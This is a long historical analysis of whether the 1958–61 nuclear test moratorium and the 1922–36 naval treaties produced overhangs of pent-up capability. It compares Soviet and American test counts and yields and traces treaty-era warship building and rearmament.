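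The Americans did make some gains. Vela brought in new people who later applied what they had learned to the 1962 tests, and Ogle thought that by the end of 1960 the country was better able to test underground than it had been a year earlier. The list of things to test also kept growing, and Bradbury reported early in 1961 that the armed forces were still asking for new weapons despite the moratorium. Harold Brown, by then director of Livermore, wrote that the halt had considerably impeded weapons development and that the laboratories would have to be very careful about adding untested designs to the stockpile. The United States therefore had an overhang of its own but was much less ready to exploit it.

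### Experiments below one pound

The most urgent part of the American backlog concerned safety. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists reported that several weapons in service, or about to enter it, might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Designers would normally have checked this with nuclear tests. That August, Los Alamos instead proposed underground experiments with nuclear yields below one pound, and Eisenhower secretly approved them at the end of December. The AEC told the laboratory that the experiments did not count as weapon tests under the moratorium.

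*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) counts 35 such experiments at Los Alamos, starting on 12 January 1960, and a smaller number by Livermore in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos experiment released as much fission energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The work started slowly because much of the laboratory's test expertise had dispersed in less than a year. But a new team came together quickly, and in the process Los Alamos recovered some of the skills it would need for full tests.

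The experiments could not clear the whole backlog. The laboratory had already tested a safer version of one weapon before the halt. For another, it could work out a safe design but could not prove that it would perform, so that weapon had to wait until testing resumed and then needed a long series of tests. The new tests also uncovered unforeseen reliability problems in the stockpile. Thorn and Westervelt concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" when it stops testing. Westervelt also helped to finish Ogle's book, so the two accounts are not fully independent, and both come from people who spent their careers in the weapons programme.

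### Nougat and Dominic

The first shot of Operation Nougat, the American underground series, took place in Nevada on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Installing the instruments for a tunnel shot normally took at least a month or two, and sealing the tunnel then took between a week and a month or so. Crews must therefore have started before the Soviet announcement or cut the routine short. An early start would fit Kennedy's decision in late July to begin preparations.

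The United States could respond to the Soviet Union with an explosion in Nevada almost at once, but getting useful measurements from it was harder. Gas from the explosion escaped through the tunnel entrance and destroyed much of the data, according to an encyclopedia article, *Operation Nougat*, which adds that this happened repeatedly in tunnel tests of the time. The article is a weak source, but its account fits Ogle's remark that at the end of 1960 many of the methods for measuring underground explosions were still poorly defined.

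Atmospheric testing took much longer to restart. Operation Dominic, the Pacific series, began in late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. In that time the government had to rebuild the task force, get Britain's permission to use Christmas Island and prepare Johnston Island for high-altitude shots. John Foster, who became director of Livermore in 1961, wrote in the foreword to Ogle's history that the return to testing was "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly."

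Ogle doesn't blame the whole eight months on the decay of the test organisation. He thought that the government would have used Eniwetok if it had kept the atoll in working order, but he doubted that the tests would have begun any sooner or that the designers would have learned any more from them. Some of the delay was political, since Kennedy was reluctant to test in the atmosphere. Once he wanted the tests badly enough, the organisation moved faster than its own estimates. Planners had allowed a year for reopening Eniwetok, and eight months was well under that, although the task force was now working from a different island.

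### How long the Soviets needed

In 1961 Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were negotiating. Some Americans estimated that so large a test series took a year or more to prepare, which would mean that the talks had been a cover for these preparations since at least the summer of 1960.

The construction on Novaya Zemlya gives this claim some support, because an extensive new test area in the Arctic takes more than a few weeks to build. But it doesn't show when anyone decided to use the area. The Soviet government had considered tests of 20 megatons or more as early as 1956, so builders could have been carrying out an older plan. Later writers may also have linked the construction to the 100-megaton bomb in hindsight, since the bomb project did not begin until July 1961.

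The American figures count against the claim. The Americans estimated that a mothballed site would take a year to prepare, but the same site had taken only three months when it was in working order. Dominic took less than eight months, even though officials had largely dismantled the test organisation. The Soviet Union's site had grown during the halt and it had bombers at an existing base, so it could probably have mounted its series within a few months of a decision. This is consistent with the seven weeks' notice Khrushchev gave the scientists before the first test, and with the speed of the Soviet restart in September 1958.

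The Soviet Union therefore probably spent a year on general preparation, but it probably did not decide a year in advance to resume testing. The test site would have looked much the same either way, because a government that only wants to be ready in case testing resumes builds the same bunkers and runways as one that plans to break out. American officials also had less freedom to prepare quietly. When Starbird approved the Los Alamos shafts in 1960, he asked for no publicity and told staff to describe the digging as routine upkeep of the site. Foster believed that the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret while the United States was "severely self-constrained" in this respect.

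After the same 34 months without tests, one side was ready to resume and the other was slow. Both had untested designs and unanswered questions. They differed mainly because of what each had done with its sites and crews, and the length of the halt alone would not have predicted the difference. For the overhang argument, this means that a backlog produces a burst only if someone has maintained the means of using it.

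### The readiness safeguard of 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The US Joint Chiefs made their support for the treaty conditional on four safeguards. The third, Safeguard C, required the country to maintain a "readiness to test in the prohibited environments", chiefly the atmosphere. If the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing again, the United States would not have to rebuild its test organisation before doing the same. The head of the AEC's readiness programme later suggested the history that became Ogle's book, as background for anyone who might have to restart testing quickly.

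Figures from the moratorium give a rough idea of what such readiness costs. For the 1960 financial year, Starbird wanted a test budget of $27.5 million and expected $8 million or $9 million of it to go on minimum maintenance at Eniwetok. In 1960, planners estimated that running the atoll with a reduced contractor staff of 300 would cost about $5 million a year without any tests. A programme like Safeguard C also needs aircraft, instruments and trained crews, so it would presumably cost much more than the upkeep of one atoll.

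Money alone may not keep an organisation ready. During the moratorium, the groups that survived best had real work to do, such as the squadron that sampled the exhaust of Rover's rocket engines. Joint Task Force 7, which had only plans to write, steadily declined. After 1963 the laboratories could still test underground, which kept their designers and many of their measurement teams busy but gave them little practice in running a test over the ocean. By 1985 Foster judged that underground testing sustained "only a small fraction" of the capability that atmospheric tests would require.

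A drawback of readiness is that a party able to respond quickly to a breakout can also break out quickly itself, and its rival cannot easily tell from the preparations which it intends.

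## Test counts and yields: whether the 1961–62 burst made up for the pause

The Soviet Union restarted quickly in 1961 because it had kept its test sites and crews in working order. Comparing its totals before and after the halt can show whether it also made up for the tests it had missed. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives yearly counts from the official list of Soviet tests that the Russian government published in 1996, and Norris and Cochran's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* gives yearly yields. The American counts below come from the Arms Control Association.

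The last column is only a rough guide to American yields. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a compilation by the United Nations committee on radiation, gives the total yield of all atmospheric tests worldwide for each year. Subtracting the Soviet yield leaves a remainder that is mostly American but includes some British tests from 1956 to 1958. The remainder excludes underground tests.

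| Year | Soviet tests | American tests | Soviet yield (megatons) | Other countries' atmospheric yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1956 | 9 | 18 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| 1957 | 16 | 32 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 | 16.2 | 40.6 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Under 0.1 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 | 86.4 | Under 0.1 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 | 133.8 | 36.6 |
| 1963 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
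| 1964 | 9 | 45 | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

### Why the published figures disagree

According to Ogle's history, the 1961 Soviet series consisted of 45 shots in 65 days, the largest of them 63 megatons. The Russian list gives 59 tests for the year, the largest of them 50 megatons. Ogle's figures are almost certainly based on what American instruments detected at the time, whereas the Russian list comes from the ministries that inherited the test records.

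American analysts followed Soviet tests mainly through sound waves and through radioactive debris that aircraft collected. In a February 1963 report attached to Gould's *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense* (1963), a panel of weapons scientists under Hans Bethe counted 44 Soviet tests in 1961 and 66 between August and December 1962. The Russian list has 15 more tests for 1961 and 13 more for 1962. The panel's account of 23 December 1962 suggests how analysts missed some of them. Three explosions took place within half an hour that day, the first two two minutes apart, and the analysts could not separate the debris or the sound signals. They might well have counted shots any closer together as one. Other tests may have been too small to notice.

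The Americans missed a larger share of Soviet tests during the burst than before the halt. Their sequential numbering of Soviet tests, given in the Office of the Historian's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee* (1963), implies a total of 120 by the end of 1961. Subtracting the 44 from 1961 leaves 76 for the years up to 1958, when the Russian list has 83. The Americans therefore detected about nine in ten of the earlier tests but only three in four of those in 1961. Comparing the American count for the burst with the Russian list for the years before it would make the burst look much too small.

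American estimates of yield, by contrast, were too high. In January 1962 Bethe's panel put the largest test at 58 megatons and another at 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group* (1962). The official figure for the second, which must be the test of 23 October 1961, is 12.5. By early October 1962 the panel thought that year's Soviet tests had released 130 megatons (Office of the Historian, *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group Meeting*, 1962). The Russian list gives 134 megatons for the whole of 1962, including at least 32 from tests after the panel met. The calculations below use the Russian list throughout, so American overestimates cannot have inflated the yields given for the burst.

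### The rush of autumn 1958

The answer depends more on which rate of testing is treated as normal than on errors in the counts, and 1958 makes that rate hard to choose. The last Soviet series before the halt ran from 20 September to 3 November and probably accounted for about 19 of that year's 34 tests. The scientists knew that a halt was likely, so they presumably brought forward some tests they would otherwise have done in 1959 or later. Those early tests make the 1958 rate look too high. They also reduced the number of tests the Soviet Union missed during the halt, so its earlier pace would suggest too large a loss.

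There is also a smaller distortion in the other direction, because the Soviet Union observed a unilateral halt from April to September 1958 and may have postponed some tests until that autumn.

The rush has a large effect on any trend line. A straight line fitted to the Soviet counts for 1955 to 1958 predicts 39 tests in 1959, rising to 66 in 1962. Without the 19 autumn tests, it predicts 20 in 1959 and 30 in 1962. The Soviet Union would probably have tested something that autumn anyway, so leaving out all 19 overstates the effect, but much of the apparent trend still depends on about six weeks of testing.

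A curve that allowed for accelerating growth would be even worse. Soviet tests increased by nearly 80 per cent a year between 1955 and 1958. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out more than 340 tests in 1962 alone, which is hard to believe of a country that had carried out 83 in its first ten years as a nuclear power.

### The missing tests

Between 1955 and 1958 the Soviet Union averaged 16.25 tests a year. At that pace it would have carried out 43 tests between January 1959 and August 1961, when it carried out none. (The calculation starts in January because the 1958 total already includes that year's two quiet final months.) In the next 16 months it carried out 138 tests, 116 more than it would have at the earlier pace, so the burst made up for the missing tests more than two and a half times over.

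If the Soviet Union had kept testing at its 1958 rate of 34 a year, it would have carried out 91 tests during the halt. In the 1961–62 burst, it carried out 93 more tests than it would have at that rate. By this estimate, its total at the end of 1962 was almost the same as it would have been without the halt.

| Assumed Soviet pace without a halt | Tests missed, January 1959 to August 1961 | Extra tests, September 1961 to December 1962 | Position at the end of 1962 |
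|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1955–58 | 43 | 116 | 73 above |
| Rate of 1958 | 91 | 93 | 2 above |
| Straight-line trend of 1955–58 | 125 | 53 | 73 below (after rounding) |
| The same trend without the autumn rush | 61 | 99 | 38 above |

The estimates therefore range from a large surplus of tests to an equally large deficit, depending on how fast the Soviet Union would have tested without the halt, which nobody could observe. It carried out 138 tests in the four years from 1959 to 1962, so the burst exactly made up for the pause if it would otherwise have averaged 34.5 a year. It never reached that number in any year outside the burst. Its busiest later years were 1978 and 1979, with 31 tests each, and from 1964 to 1969 it averaged about 16 a year. Those later tests were all underground, which was slower and more expensive, so they are not a fair measure of how often it would have tested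 in the atmosphere. But they make a steady 34 or more a year look unlikely, so the Soviet Union probably carried out more tests by the end of 1962 than it would have without the halt.

Some of that surplus may have been temporary. The Soviet Union stopped again on 25 December 1962 and did not test again until March 1964, after the 1963 treaty had banned atmospheric tests. If its scientists saw another limit coming, they may have rushed to test in 1962, as they had in 1958. If the count runs to the end of 1964, the surplus over the 1955–58 average falls from 73 tests to about 50, and the narrow surplus over the 1958 rate becomes a deficit of 57.

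The American figures are clearer. The United States tested faster after the halt than before it, but did not make up all the tests it had missed. It conducted 96 tests in 1962, a national record, up from 77 in 1958. At the end of 1962, its total was still 39 tests below what it would have reached at its 1955–58 average pace, and 202 below what its 1958 pace would have produced. At the end of 1964, it was still about 20 short of the total at the 1955–58 pace. The country had plenty of weapons to test. During the Soviet series, Time's *The Atom* reported that American laboratories had developed some 30 since the halt began and were anxious to test them fully.

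### The missing megatons

The result for Soviet yield is much firmer. The Soviet Union averaged 6.6 megatons a year from 1955 to 1958. At that rate, it would have tested 26 megatons over the four years from 1959 to 1962. The total would have been 65 megatons at the 1958 rate and 102 on a straight-line trend. The actual total was 220 megatons, more than twice the highest of these baselines, even though the rush of 1958 raises the trend.

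Norris and Cochran put the combined yield of the five largest explosions at 127 megatons, well over half of this total. The other 133 tests released about 93 megatons, which is more than the 1958 rate implies but slightly less than the straight-line trend.

Designers can also choose a bomb's yield at the last moment. If Soviet designers had tested the 50-megaton bomb at its full yield, the 1961 total would have risen from 86 megatons to about 136 with no extra tests, and they might not have learned much more. The yield figures show that the Soviet government wanted very large explosions in 1961 and 1962, but they are a poor measure of how much of the lost weapons work it had made up.

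American yields didn't recover on any baseline. The remainder in the first table fell from about 65 megatons in 1955–58 to 37 megatons in 1959–62, and nearly all of the later total came from the 1962 Pacific series. More than half of the American tests in 1962 were underground.

### What the tests achieved

Test totals count every test equally, whether it proved a new design, confirmed an old one, measured what an explosion does to a radar or a missile, or failed. They therefore don't show what the Soviet Union gained. The evidence for that comes from the American scientists who analysed the debris.

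The United States had a clear lead when the halt began. During the 1961 Soviet test series, Time reported that few people in Washington doubted the lead had shrunk badly, though the American arsenal was still larger and more sophisticated.

Bethe's panel met three times that winter and reported in January 1962 that the Soviet Union had "a highly sophisticated nuclear weapons technology". The most important gains were in weapons of 1.5 to 5 megatons. The Soviet Union had tested 12 devices in this range and could now get these yields from lighter weapons. The panel also saw much more Soviet interest in boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to increase the yield of a fission weapon. But it thought the Soviet Union would need further tests to match American technology in light weapons below a megaton.

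The panel's notes on individual tests suggest that the Soviet Union spent a good part of the series finishing or repeating old work. Of the 12 devices between 1.5 and 5 megatons, three seemed to be proof tests of designs from 1958, a fourth was very similar to a device the Soviet Union had tested that year, and at least two more were "modest but significant improvements" on 1958 tests. The panel later found that most of the unboosted fission weapons of 1961 also resembled devices from 1957 and 1958. The series also included designs that Soviet laboratories had probably developed during the halt. Another three of the 12 devices left debris quite unlike the rest, which points to a new kind of design.

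Kennedy (1962), in *President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing*, gave the public a similar account. He said that American technology in smaller weapons was still unmatched, but that the Soviet Union had made major gains in light weapons of one megaton and above. He said it had now carried out 30 tests in that range, 14 of them the previous autumn, while the United States had carried out 20 before the halt. Kennedy had a reason to stress Soviet progress, because he was explaining why he wanted to resume atmospheric tests. A later instalment of Time's *The Atom*, drawing on the panel's findings, went further, reporting that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in some respects.

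The Soviet series of 1962 had more tests and a higher total yield, but American analysts thought much of it had achieved less. Bethe's panel saw "considerable progress" in weapons of roughly half a megaton to a megaton, but the NSAM 205 Committee, a government group that reviewed the panel's work, concluded in February 1963 that the advances below a megaton were not of major military significance. The committee also saw no radical advance in the two large devices the Soviet Union tested at Christmas 1962, one of which the Americans estimated at 26 megatons.

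In August 1963, the committee's *Addendum to December 20, 1962, Report of the NSAM 205 Committee* (Office of the Historian, 1963) examined 35 low-yield Soviet tests from 1962. The best result was a family of very small boosted weapons with yields from about 2 to 15 kilotons, which gave the Soviet Union better warheads for battlefield use and air defence. Eight tests involved inefficient designs that hardly seemed worth developing any more, although the committee thought some might have been effects tests or military trials. Five others were apparently failed thermonuclear weapons or, in one or two cases, mock-ups. Overall, the committee judged that the tests had not significantly altered Soviet military capabilities.

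These assessments are limited because the analysts worked from debris, some of it too poor to interpret. They admitted that they could have missed tests of very small devices. They also could not easily judge what the Soviet Union had learned about the effects of nuclear explosions. Norris and Cochran think that five of the tests in 1961 and 1962, four of them in space, were probably related to missile defence, the subject on which American intelligence had thought Soviet designers most needed data. Such a test might be very valuable without leaving any sign of a better weapon.

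Still, the assessments were classified, so nobody wrote them to reassure the public. Together they suggest that the Soviet Union narrowed the American lead considerably in 1961, mainly in weapons above a megaton, and gained less from many of the tests that followed. It carried out 20 more tests in 1962 than in 1961, with little sign of a matching increase in military benefit.

### Bunching, return to trend or more

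For the United States, the figures support bunching. It tested faster than ever in 1962, but by the end of 1964 it had still not made up for the tests it missed during the halt.

The test counts and yields suggest that Soviet testing in 1961–62 rose above its old trend. The yields were above it on every reasonable baseline. The counts are less certain, because they could reflect only a return to trend if 1958 was a normal year, but the rush of tests that autumn and the lower rates of later decades make that doubtful.

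A Soviet total above trend is weaker evidence for the overhang argument than it may appear. Designs that had waited since 1958 can explain why the laboratories had so much to test in September 1961, and perhaps why they caught up with their old pace within months. They can't easily explain why testing continued well past that point or why the total yield was so high, since the largest bomb was a new project. The large 1962 series began in August, more than three months after the United States had resumed atmospheric testing, and looks at least partly like a response to it. So most of the Soviet surplus probably came from greater effort in a worsening confrontation, and the halt contributed mainly to the first few months of the burst.

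## Treaty and shipbuilding records: the naval limits of 1922–36 and the rearmament that followed

Warships take years to build, so naval rearmament leaves a longer record of dated decisions than a series of bomb tests does. A legislature authorises a ship and later funds it, a shipyard lays it down (starts building it), and the finished ship joins the fleet three or four years after that.

### What the treaties limited

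After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) than they could comfortably afford. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that the treaty they agreed in Washington mostly confirmed cuts that were coming anyway. Since 1919 Britain had based its military budgets on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, and the US Congress wanted to balance the budget. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said that Japan had no chance of building its planned fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, is sceptical of arms control in general, but if he is right about this, the treaty held back less building than its terms suggest.

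The three countries signed with France and Italy on 6 February 1922. Under the text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), they abandoned their capital-ship programmes and agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921. The exceptions included two new battleships for Britain and some replacements that France and Italy could start from 1927. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers. Cruisers and smaller ships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could have any number of them.

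According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, including ships still under construction. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down a capital ship or carrier and how large it was, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the ship.

In 1930 the powers agreed in London to extend the halt in capital-ship building to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. The table combines the terms of the two treaties, with those of the second taken from the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

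| Type of ship | Treaty | United States (tons) | British Empire (tons) | Japan (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
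| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | | 1,186,200 | 1,201,700 | 763,050 |

The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan's Privy Council passed its resolution on the notice on 19 December 1934 (Japan Center for Asian Historical Records, *Resolution of Privy Council*, 1934). The American secretary of state acknowledged the notice ten days later (Hull, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). The treaty therefore ended on the earliest possible date, the same day that most of the 1930 treaty expired. In the accompanying note, Saito objected to the fixed ratios between the navies and denied that Japan intended any "naval aggrandisement" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*).

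Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in March 1936, without Japan or Italy. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* has no limits on total tonnage. The treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused to accept it by April 1937. It also required four months' notice before a party laid down a ship. So at the end of 1936 Japan was free of all limits, while its main rivals could build any number of ships but had to observe limits on their size. This differs from the overhang argument, in which a limit ends completely and for everyone.

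### Where the effort went

While the limits lasted, navies put much of their effort into ships the treaties did not cover. Costlow describes how Japan and Britain turned to large cruisers, built close to the 10,000-ton limit. Japan led the world in designing them and meant them as substitutes for battleships. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) counts the naval vessels each power laid down and funded between the Washington conference and the start of 1929: 125 for Japan, 119 for France, 82 for Italy, 74 for Britain and 11 for the United States. Walsh chaired the Senate's naval committee and had long campaigned for a bigger fleet, and his count treats a small submarine as equal to a cruiser. Even so, the other powers clearly kept building while the United States nearly stopped.

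The 1922 treaty also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, point out that the powers had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly touched their carrier allowances. Each could also convert two capital-ship hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga and the Japanese Akagi and Kaga were built from such hulls. By the mid-1930s both navies had years of practice operating carriers, and their designers had moved on to ships built as carriers from the start. The treaties did not limit naval aircraft.

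Weight limits encouraged engineers to get more from each ton. The American navy, for example, adopted steam machinery that ran at higher pressures and temperatures, which gave its ships more range for the same weight. Other governments understated their ships' weight. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons when they displaced well over 11,000, and its new battleships exceeded the 35,000-ton limit by several thousand tons.

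Japan went further and prepared for the end of the limits. In the mid-1930s it laid down two fast auxiliaries that it could convert into carriers, and they became the light carriers Shōhō and Zuihō. It armed the Mogami-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, as the 1930 treaty required, but designed them to take 8-inch guns, which it fitted in 1939–40. Under the same treaty it had removed armour and guns from the battlecruiser Hiei and kept the ship for training. It began rebuilding the Hiei as a fighting ship at the end of 1936 and finished early in 1940.

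The most ambitious preparation was the Yamato class of battleships. In October 1934, about two months before Japan gave notice, its naval staff asked designers to study a battleship with 18-inch guns. The designers worked through more than twenty versions before settling on a design in March 1937. It displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns that the navy officially described as 16-inch. A yard at Kure laid down the Yamato behind screens in November 1937.

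The treaty covered building and buying ships but not designing them, so Japan could design such a ship without breaking it. The Yamato design is a clear case of a capability that a country developed during a limit and used soon after the limit ended. But the ship did not enter service until 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, because having the design ready did not shorten the four years of construction.

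### What British industry lost

A warship yard without orders can lose much of its workforce and equipment, as Britain's experience shows. According to *Factories and Plant*, a British official history of war production, the government's own factories could not make armour plate or large naval gun mountings before 1914. Private firms supplied both, and private yards built all but 49 of the 1,040 naval ships that Britain completed during the First World War. *Factories and Plant* names Armstrong-Whitworth, Vickers and Beardmore as the three firms that could both build and arm a warship. They had expanded mainly to meet the navy's orders, and there was no civilian market for battleship armour.

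*Warship Building on the Clyde* (Peebles, 1986) reports that the yards around Glasgow could not find enough profitable work for capacity designed for warships. The shortage of naval orders had already left them in severe financial trouble by 1931, when the financial crisis stopped merchant shipbuilding too. Only Beardmore failed. In 1937, officials wanted to use its works for armaments again, but the yard at Dalmuir had lost its equipment before 1933 and needed completely new tools. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval arms manufacture, reports that the backlog of machine-tool orders made this impractical. By then the whole rearmament programme was short of skilled workers and plant, and the worst bottlenecks included large guns and armour plate. The Admiralty eventually bought some of its armour from Czechoslovakia.

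The treaties were only one cause of this decline. The Treasury wanted to cut spending, and until 1932 the government continued to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. Even without a treaty, British governments of the 1920s would probably have ordered fewer battleships than before 1914. But the treaty cancelled the replacement programme that remained. It probably hurt the makers of heavy armour and big guns most, because the cruisers and destroyers that Britain went on building needed much less of either.

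It is harder to say how much the losses slowed rearmament. According to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history, industrial limits looked insuperable in 1935 mainly because the government did not expect a war and refused to disturb normal trade. The financial limits lasted longer. In 1938 the chancellor of the exchequer was still arguing that Britain's finances were a military resource that excessive arms spending would weaken. Industrial capacity became the main constraint only as the government began to lift these restrictions.

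Build times give some idea of the effect of this lost capacity. Britain built the battleship Queen Elizabeth in 26 months between 1912 and 1914, while the King George V, laid down in 1937, took 47 months. Lost capacity accounts for only part of the difference, because the newer ship was larger and more complicated and the outbreak of war disrupted its construction. As with the American test organisation after 1958, the loss of capacity made it harder to put better designs to use quickly.

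### The American build-up

When the limits ended, the United States had not built all the ships they allowed. The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) counts 372 American ships at the end of 1933, totaling 1,038,660 tons against an allowance of 1,186,000. But 288 of them, including practically all the destroyers and submarines, were older than the treaties' standard service life. The rest totaled 708,550 tons, about 60 per cent of the allowance. The United States could therefore have added some 477,000 tons of modern ships, replacing old ones as it went, without breaking any limit.

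The United States began expanding its navy three years before the treaties expired. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set aside $238 million of unemployment relief money for the navy, which eventually paid for 32 vessels. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, whose full title sets the navy's strength "at the limits prescribed by" the treaties (U.S. Congress, *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*, 1934). According to *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, the act authorised 65 destroyers, 30 submarines and one aircraft carrier, plus six cruisers left over from an earlier programme. The navy was to finish them by 1942.

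Construction of an American warship could start years after it was authorised. The Navy Department often delayed work because of budgets, a lack of shipyard space or a wish to spread the work evenly (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938). In 1936, the United States did not plan to reach the old treaty strength before 1942 (Arms Control Wonk). Much of the American shipbuilding after the limits ended was therefore work that the limits had permitted.

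Congress first authorized a fleet larger than the treaties had allowed in May 1938, almost a year and a half after the limits ended. Japan had invaded China by then, but 28 senators and 100 members of the House still voted against the bill, and some opponents demanded concrete evidence that the country was exposed to attack. Congress approved the much larger increases after war had begun in Europe.

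| Date | American authorisation | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | Replacement of old ships, up to treaty limits | Limits still in force |
| May 1938 | About 23 per cent more combat tonnage, or roughly 270,000 tons | War between Japan and China |
| June 1940 | 21 more combat ships | German advance through France |
| July 1940 | About 1,325,000 tons | Fall of France |
| 1941 | 150,000 tons | War in Europe and growing tension with Japan |
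| May and July 1942 | 2,100,000 tons | The United States at war |

The 1938 percentage and the later figures come from Walsh, except for the July 1940 tonnage. The National Interest's *Is 2020 Really 1940 for the U.S. Navy?* gives that tonnage as the amount the head of the navy requested. The request included 18 aircraft carriers and 7 battleships.

By June 1944 the authorised strength of the main combat types had reached 5,299,480 tons, about four and a half times the treaty allowance. About half of the increase came from the two acts of 1942 and nearly a third from the act of July 1940. The 1938 act, the only one that Congress passed between the end of the limits and the war in Europe, accounts for about 7 per cent. The navy never built some of the authorised ships, but the acts show when the decisions to expand were made, and most of those decisions followed military defeats or the American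 entry into the war.

### Britain, Japan and the return of the battleship

Battleships best show what happened when the limits ended, because the treaties had stopped all three main naval powers from starting new ones. Britain was the quickest to resume. Naval Gazing's *The King George V class* dates the start of design work to 1933, with the aim of laying ships down as soon as the limits ended. The Admiralty ordered the first two in mid-1936, and yards laid both down on 1 January 1937, the first day they could. Three more followed by July. As with the Yamato, planners knew when the limits would expire and prepared in advance.

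Other European powers had already started building battleships. According to Naval Gazing (2019), Germany laid down the battleship Gneisenau before Britain agreed in 1935 to let Germany rearm up to 35 per cent of British naval strength. France and Italy had used their exemptions to lay down new battleships. Their competition with each other and with Germany would probably have put pressure on Britain to build regardless of what Japan did.

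Japan's 1937 naval programme included two Yamato-class battleships and the large carriers Shōkaku and Zuikaku. Its 1939 programme added two more Yamatos and another carrier. Early in 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building anything above 35,000 tons. Japan declined to answer, and in June the three powers raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The naval history site Navy General Board points out that the 1936 treaty had not provided for an automatic increase in displacement, so they had to negotiate one. Gun sizes had already gone up. Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard* describes how Japan's refusal to sign in 1936 forced Britain to plan bigger ships with bigger guns just as it was about to lay down the King George V class.

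Secrecy helped Japan less than it might have. Its rivals never learned the Yamato's true size before the war, but Japan's refusal to give a figure was enough for them to abandon the limit.

The table shows how long each country took to turn its plans into ships, with the Queen Elizabeth for comparison.

| Ship | Type | Laid down | Entered service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth (Britain) | Battleship | October 1912 | December 1914 | 26 |
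| King George V (Britain) | Battleship | January 1937 | December 1940 | 47 |
| North Carolina (United States) | Battleship | October 1937 | April 1941 | 41 |
| Yamato (Japan) | Battleship | November 1937 | December 1941 | 49 |
| Iowa (United States) | Battleship | June 1940 | February 1943 | 32 |
| Yorktown (United States) | Carrier | May 1934 | September 1937 | 40 |
| Shōkaku (Japan) | Carrier | December 1937 | August 1941 | 44 |
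| Essex (United States) | Carrier | April 1941 | December 1942 | 20 |

Construction of capital ships, which the treaties had halted, resumed with no sign of catch-up growth. None of the three navies came close to rebuilding what it had given up in 1922. By the end of the Second World War the United States had completed ten new battleships, with a combined design tonnage of about 390,000, roughly half of what it had given up. Britain had completed five and Japan two, in each case about 30 per cent of the tonnage given up. Some of the lost tonnage was old ships that the navies would soon have scrapped anyway, and carriers and escorts took over much of the shipyard space during the war. But the restart was not especially fast. Britain laid down five battleships in 1937, whereas it had ordered at least five capital ships every year from 1909 to 1913.

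### The dispute over the carriers of 1945

The argument that the naval treaties produced an overhang therefore rests mostly on aircraft carriers. It comes from an online exchange about the AI Impacts survey of overhangs, which had found only one partial example among other technologies. A commenter proposed the American navy as a better one. He argued that the navy built few carriers in the 1920s and 1930s while aircraft designers kept improving engines, airframes and weapons, and that all this progress took effect once the United States began building at full speed. He counted each escort carrier, a small ship often based on a merchant hull, as 30 per cent of a fleet carrier. By this measure, American carrier strength rose more than eightfold, from the equivalent of 7.3 fleet carriers before the war to 61.2 by 1945.

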